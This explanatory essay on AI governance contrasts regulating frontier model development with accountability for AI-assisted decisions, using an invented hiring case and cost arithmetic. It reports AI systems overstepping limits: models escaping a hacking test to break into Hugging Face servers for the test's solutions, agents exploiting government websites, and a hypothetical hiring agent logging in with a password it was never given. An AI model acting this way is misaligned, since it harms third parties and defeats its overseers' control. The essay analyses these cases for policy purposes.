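# Where AI Governance Should Act: Frontier Development and Consequential Decisions

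## The two questions and the chain from training to decision

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutional practices through which governments, companies and the public steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and other firms adapt to many tasks, from writing software to sorting job applications. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union face two questions that people often treat as one. The first is who controls how developers build and release frontier models. The second is who is accountable when an employer, bank, insurer or public office uses AI to make an important decision about a person.

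A case from July 2026 shows the first problem. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype, which had no customers, was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Anthropic and Meta have since reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

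The second case is invented, but its details are ordinary. Teresa Boyle is one of six hundred people who apply for a job as a dispatcher at Harrow Freight, a haulage company with depots in Denver and Rotterdam. Harrow uses a screening product from Pellworth, a small software firm, which produces a score out of 100 and a short summary for each application. Pellworth rents access to the general-purpose model inside its product from Quillon, a large AI developer. Harrow's recruiter reads the forty applications with the highest scores. Boyle, who spent four of the last six years caring for her father, scores 58 and gets a rejection email.

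Boyle cannot see whether something went wrong at any of the three firms, or whether forty other people really were better. Quillon's training data may have left the model with a tendency to mark people down for gaps in their work history. Pellworth may have instructed the model to favour "continuous experience". Harrow may have set its cutoff at forty because the recruiter had only one free afternoon.

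### From chips to the rejected applicant

The chain behind Boyle's email starts with hardware. Companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC design and make the chips, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out computing power in the quantities that training needs. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much they buy, but usually not what their models will be able to do. It can refuse or limit supply and help a government find out who is training a very large model. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, suggested light duties such as identity checks on buyers of very large amounts of computing power and statements from those buyers about their plans. They also warned that heavy duties might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which a regulator would find much harder to track.

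Quillon then trains the model. Builders of older systems started from a task. A bank with records of repaid and unpaid loans, for example, would build a model that only predicted default. Quillon instead trains its model to predict missing words across an enormous body of text, and the result can summarise, translate, write code and rank job applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the maker of a single-task system knows its final use and often works on it with the customer, so both can foresee most of the harms, whereas the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Quillon knows its data and methods and can change either, or slow or abandon the training, but it has never heard of Harrow Freight.

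Testing differs for the same reason. The bank can hold back some of its loan records and check the model's predictions against what those borrowers did. Quillon has no such records to check against. It runs benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues note that those scores are often only weakly linked to performance on a real task. Quillon can therefore infer very little from a good reasoning score about how its model will rank dispatchers. Other tests belong with the developer because nobody further down the chain can run them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns developers the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Its general rule is that each actor takes the tasks it has the information and ability to carry out.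 A developer can also contain or stop a test. Axios reported that OpenAI's staff had an alert about suspicious activity weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and judged that the evaluation could go on.

At release, the developer chooses who gets the model and in what form. Quillon sells access through its own servers, so it can alter the model later or cut off a customer. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could have copied them and Quillon could not have retrieved the copies.

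Pellworth comes next, and it is the first firm in the chain to know that the model will judge job applicants. It writes the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), decides that the output will be a single number, and can test the product on sample applications or switch to another developer's model. It cannot inspect Quillon's training data, and it may be testing the product without seeing all of the instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in such a chain can add its own instructions, and each sees only those it added.

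Harrow decides to use the product for this job, sets the cutoff at forty, and chooses whether anyone looks at the other 560 applications. It knows the work, the applicants and the stakes better than either supplier. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that organisations in Harrow's position may still not know about limitations and failure modes that firms earlier in the chain have already identified.

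Formally, the recruiter then makes the decision and can overrule any score. Reed and colleagues describe a clear risk that people in this role stop exercising judgment and rubber-stamp what the system recommends. Boyle's case is somewhat worse, because the cutoff at forty decided the outcome and the recruiter never opened her application or had a recommendation about her to consider.

Boyle knows more than anyone about whether four years of caring for a parent makes her a bad dispatcher. But she knows nothing about the score, and she can't change anything unless the law gives her a way to.

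Reed and colleagues conclude that no actor in the chain has a complete picture, and that a law placing the whole burden on one of them would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. That seems right, but the actors are still unequal. Wang and colleagues add that the few developers at the top keep access to the core of the system and hold immense market power over everyone who builds on them. Pellworth can therefore ask Quillon for information but lacks the power to insist on getting it.

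"Chain" is also a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. Many hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. Supply can also be indirect, as when ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The most central firms in the network are Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the search began from a list of 36 large model providers and would naturally find the most links around them. Because one company can hold several roles, laws should attach duties to activities rather than to types of company. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) takes this approach. It groups firms by what they do (supplying inputs, building and operating systems, or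 using them) and accepts that one firm may belong in all three groups.

Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm like Pellworth, but under the EU's AI Act the deployer is Harrow. Quillon and Pellworth are both "providers" under the Act.

| Role | Term in the EU AI Act | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Quillon |
| System builder | Provider of an AI system | Pellworth |
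| Deployer | Deployer | Harrow Freight |
| Affected person | Affected person | Teresa Boyle |

### The two questions

The first question is who controls the direction, pace and safety of general-purpose AI development. Direction means which capabilities developers pursue, and pace means how soon they train and release the next model. Safety covers the tests they run, how they contain a model during those tests, and the conditions under which they hold it back. Answering the question means identifying who makes these choices and who, if anyone, can overrule them. Only a few firms do this development, but it could put anyone at risk.

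The second question is who must answer to one person for one decision: who explains it, who corrects it if it is wrong, and who compensates the person for any loss. This question involves many thousands of institutions, and the person at risk can be identified and contacted.

A good answer to one question can leave the other unanswered. Quillon could pass every existing test for dangerous capabilities and Boyle would still score 58. Toner and Fist, who favoured regulating the frontier, wrote in 2023 that harms such as algorithmic discrimination do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, so a government that looked only at the frontier would neglect them. Employment law, meanwhile, could not have helped Hugging Face, which was not a job applicant. The two questions overlap if the tendency to mark down career gaps comes from Quillon's model. Every screening product built on that model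 may then inherit the tendency, and an inquiry into one dispatcher's rejection would lead back to the developer.

### Control, responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these four words almost interchangeably in debates about AI, and the differences matter for what a law can achieve.

Control is the power to change what happens. In Boyle's case, it was divided among several parties. Quillon could have trained the model differently, Pellworth could have reworded an instruction, and Harrow could have read more applications.

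According to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, responsibility is at its core a causal link between an actor and an outcome, though it can also carry moral weight. If Pellworth's phrase about continuous experience lowered Boyle's score, Pellworth is responsible in this sense even if nobody finds out. Liability refers to the adverse legal consequences, such as damages or a fine, of what someone did or failed to do.

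Accountability is the hardest of the four. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Designing such an arrangement means deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In Boyle's case, one possible set of answers is that Harrow must account for the rejection, to her or to an anti-discrimination agency, whenever she asks.

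Under that arrangement, Harrow answers even if Pellworth was at fault. This is less unfair than it sounds, because Boyle dealt with Harrow, and Harrow can press its supplier in a way that she cannot. Cooper and colleagues allow that a legislator may choose an accountable party for its ability to pay or to give explanations, and not only for its blame. Accountability and liability can also occur separately. Harrow might explain itself, satisfy the agency and owe nothing, or its insurer might pay Boyle a settlement without anyone explaining anything.

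Regulators have traditionally started from the premise, stated by Reed and colleagues, that whoever controls something can be held responsible for it. That premise is harder to apply to long chains, a problem older than machine learning. Cooper and colleagues revisit four barriers to accountability that one of them, Helen Nissenbaum, identified in 1996. "Many hands" means that so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can tell who was at fault. "Ownership without liability" means that a software firm keeps its property rights but disclaims responsibility for the consequences in its terms of service. The other two barriers are the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer. All four could arise in Boyle's case. Quillon's contract makes Pellworth responsible for how it uses the model, Pellworth's contract makes Harrow responsible for whom it hires, and Harrow's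 recruiter says that the system scored her low.

In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, one company controlled the test, so there is little doubt that it should do the explaining, but it is still an open question whom it should explain to.

### How law came to have two tracks

Legislators took up the second question first. For roughly a decade before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, regulators worried about task-specific AI systems that scored credit, screened tenants or sorted job applicants. Wang and colleagues note that these systems raised similar concerns about fairness and explanation wherever they appeared, so policymakers could develop one set of tools for all of them, chiefly audits and impact assessments.

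The European Commission proposed the AI Act during that period, in April 2021. It sorted AI systems into risk tiers by intended use and borrowed its method of checking them from EU product-safety law. A model with no particular intended use fits badly into this scheme, so lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations of 2023 and 2024. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

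Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the resulting structure. On the track organised by purpose, a system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. After a delay agreed in 2026, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. On the other track, duties attach to the general-purpose model itself, however it is later used. Models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models, carry additional duties. Both tracks apply in Boyle's case. Quillon's model falls under the rules for models, Pellworth's product is a high-risk system, and Harrow has a deployer's duties. If Harrow had instead repurposed a general office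 assistant to screen applicants, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system.

In the United States the two tracks emerged separately. Toner and Fist's workshops were part of the early discussion of a frontier track. Toner and Fist thought licences and mandatory safety practices were premature, and recommended that government first find out what developers were doing, perhaps through a registry of large models. California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before making a covered model public, whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". The governor vetoed the bill. Colorado took the other track the same year with a law on high-risk AI systems across a wide range of domains, which the state has since replaced. By the end of 2024, the EU had both tracks in one statute, while Congress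 had enacted neither.

Wang and colleagues think the SB 1047 approach is misdirected, because harm depends on who uses a model, for what and inside which organisation, and an assessment of the model alone may miss it. This is persuasive in Boyle's case, since nobody at Quillon could have measured the effect of a line at forty in Denver. It is much less persuasive for Hugging Face, where the damage came before there was any customer or product to examine. Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties in such cases, but only as a last resort, where the danger is severe and plausible, comes from the technology itself, and cannot practically be addressed by rules about use.

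## Finding the point where a harm can be stopped

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased hiring tools and rogue models. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, who give these counts, advise lawmakers to name the harm precisely and then look for the actor in the best position to prevent it. They do not say who that is for any particular harm. Five questions go most of the way towards an answer:

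1. When does the harm arise: in training or testing, at release, when a firm builds a product, or when an institution uses it?
2. Who can see it?
3. Who can prevent it most cheaply?
4. How many deployers share the cause?
5. Can anyone undo it?

Timing comes first because a rule cannot stop a harm that happens before the rule applies. A duty that began at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) make the same point about the other break-ins of summer 2026.

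A company that controls a system often can't see all of its effects. Quillon's servers produce every score that Pellworth sells, but Quillon never learns who got the job. When something goes wrong during a developer's own test, the developer may be the only one who knows, and it may keep quiet. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. If only one party can see a harm, the law has to either rely on that party to prevent it or require that party to tell someone else.

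Lawyers call whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider". That cost has to include any damage the prevention does elsewhere. Curl and Rozenshtein list as a general problem that interventions are less targeted further up the chain. For example, a chip maker could prevent every AI harm in this section by shutting its factories, but that would also block beneficial uses of its chips. The number of deployers matters too, because each would have to repeat a downstream fix that could be made once at their common source.

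How long the law can wait depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Harrow can reopen Boyle's application after she complains, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Wang and colleagues compare harms of that kind to nuclear accidents, which governments try to prevent with strict controls on materials and plants.

### A shared defect and a misused score

Suppose that Quillon's model does mark people down for career gaps, and that 2,000 employers rely on it through products like Pellworth's. The cost figures here are invented. Quillon could correct the model for $5 million. If each employer instead spent $20,000 to test its own hiring and adjust the scores, the total would be $40 million, which is $35 million more than correcting the model.

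If the upstream fix costs M and the downstream fix costs d per deployer, the upstream fix is cheaper once there are more than M/d deployers. Here that number is 250. If only 100 employers used the model, they could fix the problem themselves for a total of $2 million, and it would make sense to leave the model alone.

The saving doesn't mean anyone will act. No employer will spend $5 million on behalf of 1,999 others, and Quillon loses little when Harrow wrongly rejects a dispatcher. This is the argument for a legal duty. But the comparison leaves out side effects. If the correction made the model slightly worse for 70,000 other customers, at a cost of $500 each, it would cancel the whole $35 million saving.

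Suppose a manager at Harrow's Rotterdam depot finds last year's hiring scores in a spreadsheet and uses them to decide which dispatchers to lay off. Pellworth designed the score to sort job applications, and it does not measure how well people have done the job since. Even a perfect model would not prevent this misuse. Quillon and Pellworth have no way of knowing about the spreadsheet, but Harrow can forbid the practice and restrict access to the file.

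| | Shared defect | Misused scores |
|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Training | Use |
| Who can see it | Each employer sees a small part | Harrow |
| Cheapest prevention | Quillon: $5 million, against $40 million downstream | Harrow: an instruction and a locked file |
| Deployers sharing the cause | 2,000 | 1 |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, but other people now have the jobs | Mostly, if Harrow reinstates people quickly |

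These answers show where a duty to prevent the harm would do the most good. Who should pay when prevention fails is a separate matter.

### The case for regulating uses

Public debate tends to skip such questions and focus on finding a single right place for all the rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a prominent advocate of regulating how AI is used. It invests in AI startups, so it has a financial interest in light rules on development. Perault (2025) makes the firm's case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*.

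Perault begins with historical examples. Lawmakers did not regulate how engineers designed the internet's basic protocols, and they have no special regime for making hammers. They punish people who use these things to break the law. But the examples are selective. Governments approve medicines before anyone can sell them and license nuclear plants before anyone can run them. AI also differs from hammers because an AI system could act on its own and cause harm outside the developer's premises while it is still being tested.

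The next premise is that existing law already covers most of the harm. Fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive trade practices are still illegal when someone uses AI to commit them, so on this view prosecutors need training and money more than new statutes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that laws written for other purposes and industries are a poor foundation. They compare the problem to technical debt in software, where each quick fix makes later work harder, and they want Congress to rebuild the system around a new expert agency. A simpler objection is that a law against discrimination is of little use to Boyle if nobody can find out whether discrimination happened.

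Perault's third premise is that rules on models would protect incumbents from competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup can't. This is a good argument against rules that cover every developer, but a much weaker one against rules that exempt small developers.

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published a more practical version of the position in February 2026. According to a summary by AI-Radar, an Italian news site, the article argues that licences and limits on publishing weights restrict only the companies that obey them, because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost. It proposes duties that grow with the risk of each use instead. The premise about copying is right for released models, but it does not apply to a model that is still on its developer's servers, as the model mainly responsible in the Hugging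 Face case was.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reach the same conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. They think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees of good behaviour from the technology itself, so society should put guardrails around its use and consequences. But even without such guarantees, a developer can test its model on a machine with no internet connection.

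"Regulating uses" also covers two different ideas. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball separates rules on conduct from rules on use. A conduct rule, such as a ban on fraud, applies whether or not someone uses AI, while a use rule applies only to AI. For example, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools (with medical and safety exceptions), although a manager may lawfully look at an employee's face and draw the same conclusion. Ball supports conduct rules and opposes use rules. Perault also mostly defends conduct rules, so his argument gives little support to the EU's duties on high-risk systems.

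a16z's later statement, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, is more moderate than the slogan and suggests some light rules on models themselves. Under its proposals, a federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological attacks and the ability to evade human control, and developers of base models would disclose some basic facts about them. It also calls for Congress to lead on rules for model development.

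### The case for regulating models

An essay in Lawfare, written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, complained that building an apartment block involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. People who want to regulate models usually rely on three premises. The first is that a dangerous ability is present wherever the model is used, so a developer that removes it protects everyone downstream. The second is that there are few developers and many users, so rules on models leave most of the economy unregulated. The third is that a regulator can examine a model before it harms anyone.

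Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) dispute the first of these premises in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Advanced systems combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on the combination and on how much computing power they get while running. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might look acceptable alone, but using them together would be dangerous. Some risks, such as a spy stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, are not properties of a model at all.

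The premise about numbers is the best of the three, but it has a drawback. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model's many applications share little except technical features such as size and training compute, so rules on the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such rules also encourage workarounds. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which produced similar crops with comparable or possibly greater risks.

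An article in Fortune (2026) argues that examining models in advance cannot cover every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist when the regulator issues the certificate. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use. This objection is strong against a certificate of general safety but weak against testing for a specific danger, because a regulator can find out whether a model can break out of a test environment without foreseeing every use of it.

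MacCarthy and Beier would regulate the development process by having policymakers oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. This addresses the Hugging Face problem better than testing the finished model would, and it is close to the third position.

### The case for regulating the large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier law to cover the companies that build the most advanced systems, and they count five to ten of these in the United States. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) The duties would cover a company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI as well as its models. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. The law can approve each drug because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. But a failure inside a bank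 can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank itself. The comparison seems fair, since AI developers keep changing models they have already released.

They also argue that rules on use cannot do this job, and their first example is deception and misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend). A model that acquires such a tendency does so in training, and the damage may begin there, before the model has any users. If the tendency survives to release, it is part of the model's weights, and users will generally be unable to detect it or competently address it. The user may even be the victim, and it makes no sense to place the duty on the person whom the model might blackmail or defraud. A legislator who regulated use anyway would have to list the dangerous uses in advance, even though the technology's uses keep multiplying.

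In terms of the five questions, the cause arises in training, every deployer shares it, and the developer has the best chance of seeing it. The events of 2026 support the argument. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. But deployers can still reduce the damage, for example by not giving an agent access to the company's bank account. Ball and Ramakrishnan also need the comparison with banks to show that the law should regulate the firm instead of the model, because this argument shows only that someone upstream must act.

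Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that use rules can be a heavier burden than people often assume, because they apply to far more people doing far more things. On their reading, a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required an impact assessment from a business that advertised a job on social media. Users would have to answer technical questions that experts struggle with, and some would give up on AI. Others would leave every decision about AI to senior management, although general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when many people experiment with them. Legislators also write such rules with present ways of working in mind, so the rules may accidentally outlaw better ones.

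This is plausible, but Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on the wording of a bill, not on measured costs, and comparing total costs would not settle the matter. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 million on compliance and 100,000 employers each spend $2,000 (more invented figures). The developers' rules cost $100 million and the employers' rules $200 million, but they protect against different harms, and the developers' rules would do nothing for Boyle. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this. They set aside narrow systems that perform a single task, such as processing insurance claims, and allow that impact assessments could be reasonable for decisions about loans or health coverage. Their argument counts against relying on use rules to control frontier risks and against very broad definitions, but it counts little against making Harrow check its own hiring.

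They consider two objections to their proposal. A developer might split itself into small companies to escape the law, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat such companies as one. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, built by firms the law does not cover. They reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

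The three camps disagree less than they appear to, because they address different harms. Perault writes about fraud and civil rights, while Ball and Ramakrishnan write about deception and biological weapons. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot manage it alone.

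### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in 37 countries who is responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's scores and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

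Experts scored the responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility combined obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same on most. Saeri and colleagues describe the ratings for deployers as moderate to high across many risks. Affected people mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts rated them highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

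So people who study AI risk broadly agree that developers and governments should carry most of the responsibility, but this doesn't show where any particular harm can be stopped. An expert who gives developers a 5 may mean that they caused the problem, that they could fix it or that they ought to, and the score doesn't distinguish these. The study's "deployer" category also covers both firms that put AI into products for customers and organisations that use it internally, so Pellworth and Harrow would get the same score. The study also didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost, so it can't be used to identify the least-cost avoider.

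The panel was skewed. Many participants volunteered, which may have attracted people who were more worried, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis or reporting. As a deployer, the bank would presumably prefer that responsibility fall further up the supply chain. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not resolve it.

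The written comments are in some ways more informative than the medians because they deal with particular harms. One participant argued that the deployer is primarily responsible for privacy harms because it chooses the supplier and decides what data to send and how long to keep it. Another, writing about discrimination, compared AI to knives and predicted that blaming the makers would eventually leave everyone with blunt knives.

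### One model's bias in many hiring decisions

The example above assumed that someone had noticed the shared defect, which made it a fairly easy case. Suppose 60 of Harrow's 600 applicants have career gaps. Harrow reads 40 applications, so without bias it would read about four from applicants with gaps. The defect reduces that to three. A difference of one could easily be chance, so Harrow would have no reason to suspect anything.

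Across 2,000 employers like Harrow, 120,000 applicants have career gaps. About 8,000 of them should be shortlisted but only 6,000 are, and a shortfall of 2,000 people is far too large to be chance. No employer could detect this from its own records, but Pellworth could by pooling its customers' results, as could a regulator with the power to collect them.

Shared errors also make it more likely that every employer will reject the same person. Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good candidate 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 30%. The employers are just as accurate on average, but Boyle may be unable to get work as a dispatcher anywhere. Real products fall between these extremes, because builders write different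 instructions and employers set different cutoffs. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly worry that an attack that works on one widely used model could make many systems fail.

Before anyone reports the problem to Quillon, someone has to check that Quillon's model is the cause. A tester could run the same applications through two products built on that model, and then through Pellworth's product with another developer's model. If the penalty for career gaps appears in both Quillon-based products and disappears when Pellworth changes models, the cause is probably Quillon's model. If the penalty remains in Pellworth's product after the change, the cause is probably Pellworth's instructions. The result will not always be this clear. Wang and colleagues warn that once a firm has fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular purpose), nobody can neatly separate the finished system into its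 original parts.

Even if the cause is in the model, the cheapest fix may be in the middle of the chain. Suppose the 2,000 employers buy from eight system builders, each of which could correct its product for $300,000. The total would be $2.4 million, less than half of what Quillon would spend. Each builder could also choose a definition of fairness that suits hiring, whereas a correction inside the model would impose one definition on every customer. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible.

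However, builders may not look for the problem unless the law makes them. One Delphi participant wrote that many specialist developers just turn on their cloud provider's bias detection and trust it. A sensible arrangement would require builders to test and correct their products, and require the developer to investigate when several builders report the same defect. Harrow would still be the only one able to reopen Boyle's application.

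### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its later corrections reach only the people who install them. For hiring, this is little more than a nuisance. Pellworth can correct its own copy, and Harrow can still be held accountable for its decisions, so more of the preventive work falls to the builder.

Deliberate misuse is much harder to deal with, because the person with the copy may be anonymous and in another country. Advocates of use rules are right that models are easy to copy, and that rules on a model therefore achieve little in these cases after its release. But they usually don't mention that this makes the developer's decision to release the model the last point at which such rules can achieve much.

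Holding back a release also stops helping once someone else publishes an equally capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which models far behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons. Strict limits on possessing such models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

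Wang and colleagues suggest looking beyond the AI industry. They trace a "risk chain", the series of steps by which a harm comes about. For a biological weapon, someone who intends harm has an idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, makes live material from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. A model may shorten the reading and planning at the start, but it does not supply a laboratory. Regulators should ask which obstacles the existing law relies on, and whether AI weakens them. Removing dangerous methods from published papers becomes less effective if a model can derive those methods. Controls on hazardous materials should remain more effective, unless AI makes it possible to use ordinary materials instead. The least-cost avoider may be a company outside the AI industry that sells biological materials.

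### Agents that act for a deployer

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser or email account. Suppose Harrow tells an agent to find candidates for its next dispatcher vacancy. When a job site refuses to show it a profile, the agent finds an employee's password in an old email, logs in and continues the search.

This harm has causes at three points in the chain. The agent's tendency to get around obstacles probably comes from Quillon's training. Pellworth gave the agent a browser and an email tool, and Harrow connected it to a mailbox full of passwords. The easiest way to prevent this one incident is for Harrow to keep the agent out of the mailbox. If 2,000 employers use agents with the same tendency, a fix by Quillon would take less work, provided Quillon knows how to make one. Dhar and Sedoc doubt it. They cite Anthropic's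 disclosure in October 2026 that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites, and they see no obvious fix for such problems. Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore worthwhile even when the cause lies earlier in the chain.

Dhar and Sedoc treat that disclosure as a reason to regulate use, but Ball and Ramakrishnan could equally cite it as a reason to regulate developers. Because the agents were Anthropic's own, either kind of rule could have applied to Anthropic. The choice matters more when Harrow uses an agent that it did not train and may not understand.

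Harrow may also never find out, because it gets a list of good candidates and the login looks ordinary to the job site. Unless Pellworth's product records each action, nobody can work out afterwards which of the three firms could have prevented the problem. Fortune's objection to one-off certificates is most convincing here, since Quillon's tests before release would not have covered an email tool that Pellworth added later. Harrow can change the password but cannot undo the agent's visit, so a review at the end of the month is too late. The product needs to stop and ask the recruiter before it uses a password that nobody gave it.

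## Choosing which developers a frontier law covers

A frontier law needs a coverage trigger, the fact that brings a company or a model under the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares frontier rules from several jurisdictions and finds that they take similar approaches but differ over whom they cover. A trigger that is too narrow leaves out the model that causes harm, while one that is too wide makes small firms write safety plans for risks they can't create and uses up the time of the few officials who understand the subject.

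### What each trigger measures

Most frontier laws cover developers based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a developer can estimate this number before training starts and that others can verify it. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research identifies 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, as the point where models become dangerous. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

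A law could refer to dangerous capabilities directly. A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model, or system combining several models, that shows or could be modified to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to such triggers for three reasons. First, nobody agrees on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. Second, the properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Third, developers have a reason not to test, because a developer that never tests its model for hacking never learns that the law covers it. The break-ins of summer 2026 weaken the first objection, at least for hacking. The third still holds unless someone other than the developer tests the model.

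Research spending shows how hard a company is trying to reach the frontier. Revenue shows what it can afford to spend on compliance and, very roughly, how widely it sells. The number of users shows how many people a failure could reach, which matters for a flaw in a popular chatbot. But the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no users, so a trigger based on users alone would have missed it.

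Legislators can also combine triggers, using "or" to cover more models or "and" to cover fewer. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with performance similar to such a model's. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the LawAI paper, the May version reduced the risk of missing efficient models, while the final version reduced the risk of covering models that were cheap to train.

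### Calculating training compute

For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

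Suppose Quillon's model has 400 billion parameters and Quillon trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the American threshold of 10^26.

Like other developers, Quillon will train its model further after the main run, so that it follows instructions and reasons through problems. If this adds 10%, the total is 1.056 × 10^26, which puts the model above the American threshold if the law counts the extra training. This question mattered little when the first thresholds were set, because the standard view was that the main run used about 99% of the total. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%.

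Smaller accounting choices also matter when a model is this close to the threshold. If a crash forces Quillon to repeat 5% of the main run, counting the repeated work raises the total to 1.008 × 10^26. If the model is sparse, using only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, the estimate for the main run falls to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold.

### What the laws and bills say

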